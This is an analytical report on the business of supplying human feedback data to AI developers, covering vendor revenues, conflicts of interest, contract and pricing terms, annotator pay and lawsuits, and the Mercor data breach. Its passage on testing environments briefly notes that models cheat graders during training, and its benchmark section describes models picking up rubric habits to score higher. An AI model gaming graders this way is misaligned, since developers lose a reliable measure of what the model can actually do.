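The table gives the latest figures for each vendor up to November 2026, with two rows for Mercor. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's figure for the first half of 2026 comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises in Chinese a financial document that The Information obtained. NDTV reported Mercor's November claims. Handshake's revenue figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, and Scale's comes from a Bloomberg report quoted in ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Snorkel's figure comes from Reuters, and most of the others come from Contrary Research.

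| Vendor | Revenue | Basis | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Leaked document | $10 billion, October 2025 | Funding round |
| Mercor | $3 billion run rate, November 2026 | Company statement | $20 billion, November 2026 | Company statement on funding round |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion run rate, 2026 | Press report, unnamed sources | $3.5 billion, January 2022 | Funding round, before it sold AI training |
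| micro1 | $500 million run rate, August 2026 | Contrary Research, basis not given | $500 million, September 2025 | Funding round |
| Turing | About $300 million run rate, undated | Company statement | $2.2 billion, March 2025 | Funding round |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, 2024 | Company statement, according to Contrary Research | $24 billion, September 2025 | Forbes estimate |
| Scale AI | $870 million, 2024 | Press report | $29 billion, June 2025 | Implied by Meta's purchase |
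| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million run rate, September 2026 | Company statement | $3.5 billion, September 2026 | Company statement on funding round |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the vendors, partly because a run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, can be much higher than a growing company's actual revenue. Mercor's run rate was $2 billion in June 2026, or about $167 million a month. Its revenue over the first half of the year averaged only $102 million a month, equivalent to $1.2 billion a year.

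Even annual revenue can be uncertain when a company is private. Bloomberg put Scale's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, whereas Kourabi and Patel put it at more than $1.4 billion.

#### Gross revenue and what the vendor keeps

The larger problem is that the marketplaces report gross revenue, which includes the money they pass on to annotators. When Mercor's run rate passed $450 million in September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the figure reportedly included everything customers paid. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* (2025) relayed the defence that audit firms recommend this practice and that Surge and Scale also follow it.

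The practice is legitimate, but it makes a staffing business look as if it has more money to spend on itself than it does. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, a run rate of $3 billion leaves about $1 billion. Investors valued Mercor at roughly 7 times its gross revenue, or 20 times what it keeps. If Handshake and micro1 pass on 60% to 70% of their revenue, as seems typical of marketplaces, Handshake keeps $300 million to $400 million of its $1 billion and micro1 keeps $150 million to $200 million of its $500 million.

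Snorkel's revenue also covers experts' pay, but Snorkel treats that pay as a cost of making a product, which it can price separately. Suppose a dataset takes $600,000 of expert labour. A marketplace might bill one developer $900,000 and keep $300,000. A product vendor might sell the dataset to two developers at $600,000 each, collect $1.2 million and keep $600,000. The product vendor then reports a third more revenue for the same amount of expert labour. Comparing Mercor's $3 billion with Snorkel's $350 million therefore doesn't show how much more expert work Mercor's customers bought.

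### A few very large customers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had over 100 customers, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

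Both statements can be true. Suppose Mercor had 100 customers in the first half of the year, and 15 of them developed foundation models. Those 15 would have paid an average of $37 million each. The other 85 would have paid $55 million in total, or about $650,000 each. Adding customers of that size does little to reduce the company's dependence on the largest ones.

Foody says businesses outside the AI industry have begun to test and train their own models, so the mix may have changed since June. Mercor's fundraising documents list Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp as customers, and forecast that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. But they also forecast nearly $69 billion in revenue for that year, about 23 times the November run rate, so they are weak evidence about the company's future.

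Surge also depends on a few large customers. Meta spent $150 million with it in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue that year, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. OpenAI stopped buying from Surge in 2025 but kept buying from other vendors, which suggests that large customers can leave fairly easily.

A smaller developer choosing a vendor should consider that, with a $500,000 order for honesty comparisons, it will probably get less access to the vendor's best annotators and managers than a customer spending $25 million. An environment start-up with two customers may give it more attention, but may also close if the other customer leaves.

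### How much developers spend

Most evidence about developers' spending comes from outsiders. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other developers, while using fewer vendors. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its agents, at about $20,000 each. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, so they can't be a large part of its data spending.

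Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a start-up's first customer. It discussed a plan to spend $1 billion or more on environments, which is small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain compare it with a projection that OpenAI's research computing would cost about $19 billion in 2026.

ddkang argues that human data probably costs more than the computing used to train leading models. This seems to contradict the comparison that Barber and Denain make, but ddkang is concerned with post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The $19 billion covers all of OpenAI's research computing, which includes the initial training and every experiment. Human feedback can be the largest cost of one stage and still be a small part of the whole.

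#### The $10 billion estimate

The JOAI's *OpenAI Boosts Data Spending Alongside Tesla's Robotaxi Tests* reports that AI laboratories spend over $10 billion a year on specialised training data. The JOAI is a news digest that AI models write with little or no human review, and it gives no method for the figure, so it needs checking against other evidence.

The vendors' own figures for 2025 fall well short of $10 billion. Mercor earned less in all of 2025 than the $614 million it earned in the first half of 2026. Handshake's run rate had reached only $550 million by January 2026. Scale was aiming for $2 billion in 2025 before several large customers left. If Scale had met that target and Surge had repeated its $1.2 billion, these four companies, plus $300 million for Turing and $100 million for micro1, would total about $4.8 billion. Smaller vendors, in-house teams and growth at Surge could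 account for part of the remaining $5.2 billion, as could a definition of training data that includes more than human feedback.

Slator, a research firm that covers the language industry, uses a broad definition of that kind. Its *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* (2026) estimates that outside spending on AI data, including datasets, services and software platforms, will reach $9.3 billion in 2026. Slator expects growth of 18% a year, which would imply about $7.9 billion for 2025. It calls its estimate indicative and says the market's boundaries are still fluid.

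Other estimates vary widely. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry*, which Scale AI commissioned, put the American annotation market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. Contrary Research estimates $35 billion to $70 billion. It starts with $700 billion of capital spending by five large technology companies, counts half of that as spending on computing, and assumes that AI companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing. That ratio comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. The calculation also applies a ratio meant for AI developers to companies such as Amazon, which build data centres to rent to all kinds of customers.

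An estimate of several billion dollars in spending for 2025 is well supported. Spending could have exceeded $10 billion under a broad definition, but that figure is not a sound estimate of spending on human feedback, and is even less suitable as an estimate of spending on alignment.

### Chinese buyers and vendors

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported in 2026 that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got that estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

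The vendor figures reported so far account for less than a fifth of the total. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) cites Forbes as reporting that Chinese laboratories provide at least $50 million in recurring revenue to AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, and about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At Mercor's June run rate, 2% is $40 million a year. The remaining $410 million or so would have to come from firms such as Surge and Turing, or from larger sales by AfterQuery.

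There is better evidence that the trade exists than of how large it is. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) identified at least nine American vendors that work with Chinese laboratories. The evidence varied by vendor and did not show that all nine had sold environments. Data reviewed by ChinaTalk indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge has sold environments to two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments greatly improved those developers' models.

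The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has no comparable control on training data. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American free-market group, wants targeted restrictions on sales of training data to China and closer scrutiny of vendors that also hold federal contracts. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force and, according to Forbes, supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes the listing.

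The case for restrictions is stronger for some products than for others. An environment that trains a model to find security flaws could help an attacker, though ChinaTalk did not establish that any of the reported sales involved cybersecurity or biology. A dataset that teaches models to refuse requests for poisons protects more people if Chinese developers train on it too. A rule covering all training data would block both, so it would need an exception for safety data.

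China has vendors of its own, and its rules favour them. Since 2024, bulk exports of data have needed regulators' approval. For *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data*, Feng and Cao (2025) visited Sapien AI, a Canadian company that opened an office in Shenyang partly because data for models trained in China has to stay in the country. Shenyang also offers data companies cheap loans and flexible office space. Sapien's staff were labelling street maps for self-driving cars, which is much simpler work than writing rubrics.

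Chinese investors are also funding local firms that aim to undercut American vendors on expert data. In *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* (September 2026), Osawa reported on one that had only $30 million in orders. Meanwhile, Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

A developer outside China first needs to know whether competitors anywhere can buy the same product. Vendors sell some standard datasets to several customers, and an exclusive environment costs roughly four to five times as much as a shared one. Exclusivity may be worth that price for a skill that sets the developer's product apart, but seldom for safety feedback.

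### Conflicts of interest

#### When a competitor owns part of the vendor

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI division. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale. Kourabi and Patel say instead that several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale, because they wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they most wanted.

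Meta's shares carry no votes, and the main concern was that Meta could learn about buyers' orders for feedback, which show what a developer is working on. If a developer asks for 5,000 difficult tasks about drug interactions, anyone who sees the order can guess that its model does badly on them and that a medical product may be on the way. A shareholder can learn such things without controlling the vendor, and so can a company that hires the vendor's managers. Buyers therefore need to know who can see their project records as well as who owns the shares.

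The chipmaker Nvidia is both a customer of Mercor and an investor in it. It uses Mercor's data for its Nemotron models. According to *Nvidia обсуждает инвестиции в поставщика данных Mercor при оценке в $20 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report, it paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter. In November 2026, CNA (2026) reported that Nvidia had joined the $750 million funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion. All the new investors together got less than 4% of the company, so Nvidia's share from the round is far smaller than Meta's share of Scale.

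A customer that competes with Nemotron still has reason to ask whether Nvidia receives any information about projects. An investor's purchases are also a financial concern because they raise the revenue that supports the value of its stake. If Nvidia paid $50 million in a quarter, that would be about a tenth of Mercor's quarterly revenue at the June run rate, enough to matter but too little to explain Mercor's growth.

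A vendor's ownership can also change after a developer has signed a contract. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Mercor's chief executive had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it. A developer that had used both companies to avoid relying on one would have been left with a single vendor.

#### When the vendor also writes the test

Several vendors that sell training data also produce tests of model performance. Surge had eight public benchmarks by August 2026, covering subjects from mathematics to professional judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both been Surge customers, have cited its benchmarks when releasing models. Contrary Research sees this as a sales opportunity, because a vendor whose benchmark reveals a model's weakness is well placed to sell the data to correct it.

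A vendor that sells both training data and the tests used to evaluate the model has a conflict of interest. It gains from a test that shows the model needs more training, and later from one that shows the training worked. The results can mislead even if the vendor doesn't cheat. If the same pharmacists write the training and test rubrics, both will reward their habits, such as always naming paracetamol as the alternative to ibuprofen. A model can pick up those habits and score better without giving patients better advice.

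In September 2026, Mercor reported that after it trained an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks, the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29% on a separate 480-task benchmark, a gain of about 54 tasks. Because the test tasks were separate, the model could not simply memorise them. But Mercor sold this kind of training, and only a test by someone with no stake in the result would show how much of the gain carries over to other people's tasks.

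More vendors are starting to offer both training and evaluation. Mercor now sells both to businesses outside the AI industry, and Snorkel plans to support third-party evaluations. A developer can keep the convenience of a single training vendor and still protect the result by having its own staff or another firm write the final test. The developer should also withhold that test from the training vendor, which could otherwise build its next dataset around it.

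### Using several vendors

Anthropic buys environments from many companies. Kourabi and Patel think it does this to make the products interchangeable and drive down prices. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors and is building its own team so that it can rely on them less.

Having several vendors also protects a developer if it suddenly loses one. Scale lost major customers after the Meta deal in June 2025. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reported in spring 2026 that Meta had paused its contracts with Mercor within days of a data breach. In either case, a developer that already worked with another vendor could move its projects there, but one without an alternative would have to delay training while it found and vetted a replacement.

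This protection costs money because each vendor needs a contract, a security review, instructions and someone to check its work. Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with its vendors. In most fields it apparently also requires them to use particular technical frameworks, so that environments from different companies run the same way.

A developer can roughly estimate whether a second vendor is worth having. Suppose the vendor costs $300,000 a year to vet and manage. If the developer sees a 10% chance each year of having to drop its main vendor, and the interruption would cost $2 million, a ready replacement is worth up to $200,000 a year as insurance. To cover its cost, the second vendor must also provide at least $100,000 a year in lower prices or better data, which is 1% of a $10 million budget. A third vendor would cost another $300,000 a year but add much less insurance, because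 one working replacement is usually enough.

Splitting work among more vendors also means that more companies hold a developer's prompts and safety instructions and could leak them, although it limits how much any one leak reveals. In July 2025, two documents for Surge's workers leaked, one of them a spreadsheet of websites to use and avoid when training Claude.

Two vendors may supply some of the same annotators. Before Mercor sold directly to model developers, it recruited more than 1,000 engineers for them through Scale. A developer that bought from both companies to compare their annotators' judgments might have been comparing some of the same people. To find out, it would need to ask each vendor where its annotators came from and whether other firms had supplied them.

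## Setting the contract, the price and the pay

Once a developer has chosen a vendor, the two must agree on what the developer is paying for. This settles who loses money when the work contains mistakes. Suppose the developer wants pharmacists to write rubrics for questions about drug interactions. The vendor could charge for the pharmacists' hours, for each rubric they submit, or only for rubrics the developer accepts. It could also sell a finished set of rubrics, or build an environment that no other customer can use.

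| Unit of sale | Who bears the risk of poor work | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | The developer | Thoroughness, but also slowness |
| Task, paid on submission | The developer, unless the vendor has promised free rework | Speed |
| Accepted item | The vendor, or the annotator if the vendor withholds pay | Passing the acceptance test |
| Finished dataset | The vendor while making it, the developer once it has bought it | Data that many customers would buy |
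| Exclusive environment | The vendor until the developer accepts it, then the developer | A close fit to one developer's needs |

Hourly pay suits work whose difficulty is hard to predict. A pharmacist who needs 40 minutes to trace an unusual drug interaction is paid for all of that time, but so is one who spends 40 minutes on an easy rubric. With a fixed fee of $60 per rubric, a pharmacist who finishes in 20 minutes earns $180 an hour, while one who spends 40 minutes checking sources earns $90 an hour.

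Paying only for accepted items gives the vendor a reason to catch mistakes before delivery. However, annotators will work to whatever the acceptance test measures. If the developer checks only that each rubric has at least seven criteria and a warning, annotators will meet those requirements but may neglect the quality of the criteria. Paying this way also tempts the developer to reject usable rubrics, because it can avoid the fee and still learn from them.

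A developer can read a sample of a finished dataset before paying for it, but the vendor wrote the data without knowing what the developer's model gets wrong. An exclusive environment can fit the model much better, though no other customer will find its faults. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy website copies on sale.

The vendor may pay its annotators on a different basis from how it charges the developer. If it charges by the hour but pays annotators a fixed fee per task, they have a reason to hurry even though the developer is paying for thoroughness. A developer should therefore also ask how the vendor pays its annotators.

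### What tasks and environments cost

Most of the people who gave Barber and Denain a price for a single RL task put it between $200 and $2,000. A complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. A copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, 15 times as much as a copy of a simple website. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and the founder of an environment company said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter.

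The cheapest task may be poor value once training costs are included. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A $200 task therefore costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If the expensive tasks all work and the developer discovers the broken cheap ones only after training, the cheap tasks lose their advantage when about 41% of them are broken. That is a high failure rate, so price alone is no proof that the $2,000 task is better value. (The calculation leaves out any harm that a broken grader does to the model.)

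### An order for $1 million

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and advertises average pay of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article. On those terms, a $1 million order would pay annotators about $666,000 for 6,000 hours of work and leave Mercor with the other $334,000.

The next steps assume that each item takes half an hour and that the developer rejects one item in five. Neither figure comes from a real contract. The annotators then produce 12,000 items at about $83 each, of which 9,600 are usable. If the developer pays for the rejected items too, each usable item costs about $104.

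Under other terms, the vendor or the annotators would bear that loss. The annotators have to produce 15,000 items to deliver 12,000 usable ones, because a fifth of the replacements will fail too. That takes 7,500 hours.

| Who pays for the rejected fifth | What it costs them |
|---|---|
| The developer | $104 per usable item instead of $83 |
| The vendor | It keeps $167,500 of the $1 million instead of $334,000 |
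| The annotators | They earn $89 an hour instead of $111 |

A vendor that could lose half its share has good reason to check work before delivery, but also to pass the loss on to annotators, which costs it nothing immediately.

Repairing rejected items can cost less than discarding them. If an annotator can fix each of the 2,400 rejected items in 15 minutes, the repairs take 600 hours. At an effective price of about $167 an hour, the developer pays another $100,000 and gets 12,000 usable items at about $92 each. The annotator can only repair an item after understanding what was wrong with it, so a rejection should come with a reason.

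The assumption about time per item has a larger effect than the one about rejection. The order produces 18,000 items at $56 each if an item takes 20 minutes, and 6,000 at $167 each if it takes an hour. A developer that wants careful fact-checking has to allow for the extra time in the price, or it will get fewer items than it planned.

### Pilots, batches and acceptance tests

A pilot would let the developer replace those assumptions with measurements. For $50,000, it could buy about 600 items, time the work and count the rejections. If it rejected 20%, the true rejection rate for similar work would probably be between 17% and 23%.

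However, the main order may turn out worse than the pilot, since the vendor has an incentive to put its best annotators on the pilot. Lambert also reports that vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. The developer can reduce both problems by agreeing on the full price before the pilot starts and asking the vendor to keep the same annotators for the main order.

Lambert describes a typical contract for preference comparisons, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The developer and vendor refine the instructions in the first weeks, and expect to throw away more of that early work than of later work. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the data improving its model.

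This pattern is a reason to start with small batches. Suppose the developer rejects 40% of items in the first two weeks and 10% in the remaining four. With six weekly batches of 2,000, it rejects 20% of the 12,000 items. If it instead orders 500 in each of the first two weeks and spreads the other 11,000 over the last four, it rejects only 1,500, or 12.5%, and the cost of a usable item falls from $104 to about $95. The saving depends on annotators improving because of the developer's weekly comments, rather than just through practice on more items.

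The developer also has to be ready to train on each batch as it arrives, or it can't tell the vendor what to change. Lambert describes inexperienced teams having to keep buying comparisons in the last weeks, even though they don't trust the models that produced the answers. Postponing the work is difficult because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding. A right to cancel after the second batch would protect the developer better than a right to delay.

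Paying batch by batch also gives the developer some leverage. Lambert reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Small customers have less leverage, because vendors with too few annotators prioritize large or well-known customers.

The contract needs to define the acceptance test before work begins, including which instructions apply, how many items the developer will check, how soon it must respond and who settles disputes. If a developer checks 200 items chosen at random from a batch of 2,000 and rejects 20%, the rejection rate for the whole batch would probably be within about 5 percentage points of that. The contract should also specify whether the developer can return the whole batch or only the faulty items when a sample fails.

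Testing an environment takes more work. If the model never passes a task, the task may be very hard or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers want another annotator to solve such a task without help, which shows that it is possible. Pass rates also depend on the model, so the contract should name the version the vendor must test against. Another founder said that stopping models from cheating a grader takes many rounds of revision. Some cheating may appear only during training, after the developer has paid, so the developer needs a period in which the vendor must fix graders for free.

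Data that passes an acceptance test may not improve a model. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never goes into a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the work.

### Exclusivity and ownership

An exclusive environment costs four or five times as much as a shared one, which is roughly what a vendor would charge if it expected to sell the shared version to four or five customers. The tasks will eventually become too easy for the developer's model, so exclusivity for six or twelve months might provide most of the benefit for less money.

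A developer can have exclusive use of a dataset without owning it. Lambert warns that vendors' standard terms often forbid customers from publishing the data, sometimes in the fine print. A developer that hopes to publish a safety dataset should negotiate that right at the start, because the vendor has less reason to agree once it is paid.

The contract also needs to say who may use rejected items. If the developer can train on them without paying, it gains by rejecting good work. If the vendor can sell them elsewhere, a competitor may see the developer's prompts. A fair arrangement would bar the developer from using the rejected answers and the vendor from reusing the prompts.

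The vendor should also guarantee that it has the right to sell what it delivers. Plaintiffs suing Mercor claim that it trained customers' models on material that other companies may own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims. If a court upheld such a claim, the vendor's customers might have to remove the data from later training, and would want the contract to make the vendor pay.

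### Advertised rates and actual earnings

The rates below come from Dagens PS. They are advertised rates or averages from job sites, not what annotators earned after unpaid time.

| Work | Rate per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Experts on LinkedIn's trial marketplace | Up to $150 | Advertised maximum |
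| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Labelling in Swedish | €26 or more | One company's recruitment offer, reported by Yle |

A doctor who had worked through Mercor for a year said its hourly pay matched what he earned in medicine. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claims that developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, which would help keep expert rates high.

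There is much less evidence about pay by country. An Italian lawyer said his legal projects started at about $80 an hour, which is within Mercor's advertised range. Dagens PS reports that workers posting on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3 an hour, but it does not say where they lived or what work they did. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that the Russian company Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor but has a reputation for steadier work and better management.

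Unpaid time can bring actual pay below any of these rates. Applicants on Reddit complain of unpaid tests and interviews that lead to no work. One annotator wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a platform owed them $3,000 and had closed their account for alleged cheating, which they denied.

Suppose an annotator paid $60 an hour does 20 hours of tasks, spends 2 hours on an unpaid test and 6 hours waiting for work, and loses a tenth of the pay to rejections. They earn $1,080 for 28 hours, or about $39 an hour.

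Even a high hourly rate may not add up to a full income. Mercor claims to pay out more than $4 million a day, or $28 million a week. That is about $930 for each of the roughly 30,000 contractors active each week in May 2026, or a little over 8 hours of work at $111 an hour. The two figures may not cover the same period, and some contractors surely work full-time, but the average suggests that most work part-time.

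### Shorter time limits and cancelled projects

A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria worked through an unnamed vendor on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and annotators got no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total, which would cut her income by more than 90% even at the same hourly rate. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the page in the hope of finding a task.

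She also described faulty tasks, rubrics that changed and team leaders who rarely answered questions. Her colleagues worried that the platform would remove them over one poorly rated task. Bianet did not name the vendor, so no company could respond to her account.

Another annotator told Bianet that he had spent two years on a project for Yandex when all 30 members of the team learned by email that it was over. In November 2025, Mercor contractors accused the company of dismissing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower rate, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

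These accounts come from people who were willing to complain, so they don't show how common such treatment is, but they do show how a developer's decisions can hurt annotators. A developer may cut a time limit to save money or cancel a project because its plans have changed. If the contract does not require notice, the vendor can stop paying the annotators at once.

#### Lawsuits over employment status

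Vendors usually treat annotators as independent contractors, who in the United States generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that the vendors control the work so closely that annotators are legally employees.

Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassifying contractors, not paying them for waiting time, and harming them by making them evaluate disturbing content. Such settlements normally leave employment status undecided. Bianet reported in mid-2026 that Surge AI faced class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. Futurism, citing New York Magazine, reports that Mercor faced three class actions over its use of contractors in the seven months before its data breach. The claims against Surge and Mercor were still allegations in those reports.

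Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that it complied with all relevant laws and that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the later breach lawsuits, which also concern how it monitored contractors' computers. In that statement, Mercor did not directly address whether contractors should be employees.

A ruling against the vendors would raise prices. If all the annotators on the $1 million order were American employees, the vendor would owe up to 7.65% of their pay in payroll taxes, or about $51,000. That is roughly $4 an item, not counting any overtime or pay for time spent waiting.

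### Whether better conditions produce better judgments

Direct evidence of how fatigue or haste affects feedback work is hard to find, though it seems obvious that a tired or hurried pharmacist will miss more drug interactions. Lambert lists related questions as open, including how the workplace affects annotators' preferences, whether repetitive labelling changes those preferences, and whether professionals follow the buyer's instructions or their own values.

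Researchers at Utrecht University found that unpredictable work and poor conditions on online platforms contribute to anxiety and burnout. They mainly studied simple, low-paid tasks, but Bianet extends their findings to expert work because the experts it interviewed described similar conditions. The harm to annotators' health is a good reason to improve conditions, but developers can't use the finding to estimate how many more labels will be wrong.

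The most useful evidence on pay is indirect. Liu and colleagues found that annotators' choices improved a reward model much more when the annotators followed a full procedure that included checking facts and running code. The study did not vary pay, but these checks take time, so annotators are likely to skip them if the time limit is too short or if a fixed fee means that extra time lowers their hourly pay. Higher pay may attract people with rarer expertise, but once they are hired, paying them more for the same rushed task may change very little.

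A developer can test this on its own order by randomly assigning annotators to two groups that judge the same 600 items, one with a limit of 15 minutes per item and the other with 30. Both groups earn the same hourly rate, and someone who doesn't know which group did the work checks the answers. At the prices above, the test costs about $75,000. Suppose 15% of judgments are wrong with the shorter limit and 10% with the longer one. The longer limit costs about $42 more per item and prevents five errors per hundred items, so it is worth paying for if a wrong label costs the developer more than about $830. The developer could also pay bonuses for measured accuracy, but this requires a reliable way to check the work.

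### Confidentiality and the Mercor breach

A vendor holds the developer's prompts and instructions and the annotators' personal records, all of which are sensitive. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. A group called TeamPCP had hidden code in the tool to steal login credentials, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

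In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring. Mercor had emailed experts in early April about an incident, but this notice came almost three months after the intrusion ended.

#### What was exposed

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that lists about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These figures add up to just over four terabytes,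 but they come from public reports, so they may not be independent of the hackers' claim.

Mercor said that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people, which is consistent with Mercor's statement because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the breach.

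It is less clear how much AI developers were harmed. Early reports that hackers had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. Mercor later said that customer data was affected only to a limited extent because many customers use their own platforms, which suggests that customers who worked on Mercor's systems were more exposed. Mercor privately gave each customer the findings that concerned it.

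#### Whether Meta resumed work

Meta paused its projects with Mercor within days. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, reports that the pause was indefinite and that other laboratories were reconsidering their work with the company. On 23 April, Meta said the work was still paused while it investigated. Teiss later reported that Meta had ended the relationship after a security review, so the work does not appear to have resumed.

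OpenAI and Anthropic also investigated, but Mercor later named both to potential investors as top customers. The Information's account of that list does not mention Meta. This is only weak evidence that Meta had left, because the list may have been incomplete.

#### Terms that would limit the damage

A developer can reduce its exposure by having annotators work on its own platform, so that the vendor never stores the prompts or finished rubrics. The platform costs money to build and gives the developer more security work. It also doesn't protect the interview videos and identity documents that the vendor collects when hiring. The developer can ask the vendor to delete those after a fixed period, but it may want some records kept as proof of who did the work.

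The contract should also give the vendor a deadline, perhaps 72 hours, for reporting a suspected breach, and let the developer suspend work while it investigates. Annotators would lose income during a suspension, even though they have no control over the vendor's security. Guaranteeing them two weeks' pay would cost about $51,000 if the 6,000 hours of the $1 million order were spread evenly over six months, or about half that if the vendor could immediately move half the annotators to other work.

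## Choosing the judges and writing their instructions

An acceptance test is useful only if the developer and the annotators agree on what they are looking for. If a developer tells annotators only that its model should be "honest about uncertainty", one may reward a cautious-sounding answer that another marks down as vague.

The phrase covers at least three situations. In the first, the facts are settled. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reprints instructions that warned annotators about false doubt. Under those instructions, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is misleading. In the second, the evidence is thin. In the third, the user has left something out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, give the example of a user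 who asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years without giving an interest rate.

An instruction that annotators could apply might therefore read: "If the facts are settled, state them plainly. If the evidence is thin, say so and explain what is known. If the answer depends on something the user left out, ask for it."

Narrow questions also help. OpenAI at first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it made them speculate about how someone would use the text. It asked instead whether the answer contained violent or sexual content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

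Instructions also need a rule for when aims conflict. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks. They could make an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and lending.

The developer can test draft instructions by having two annotators separately judge the same 50 answers. Suppose they agree on 47 when asked whether the answer tells the user to ask a pharmacist, but on only 31 when asked whether it is suitably cautious. Two people flipping coins would agree on about 25, so the second question needs rewriting.

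### A medical question judged two ways

A patient asks, "I take warfarin. Can I take turmeric capsules for my sore knees?" Doctors have reported a few cases in which turmeric seemed to strengthen warfarin's effect, but there is little good evidence beyond that.

Answer A says turmeric is a natural anti-inflammatory that is fine with warfarin at normal doses. It explains how to take the capsules, tells the user to stop if they notice unusual bruising, and suggests swimming and a knee support. Answer B says in two sentences that turmeric may add to the risk of bleeding, the evidence is limited, and the user should ask their warfarin clinic before starting.

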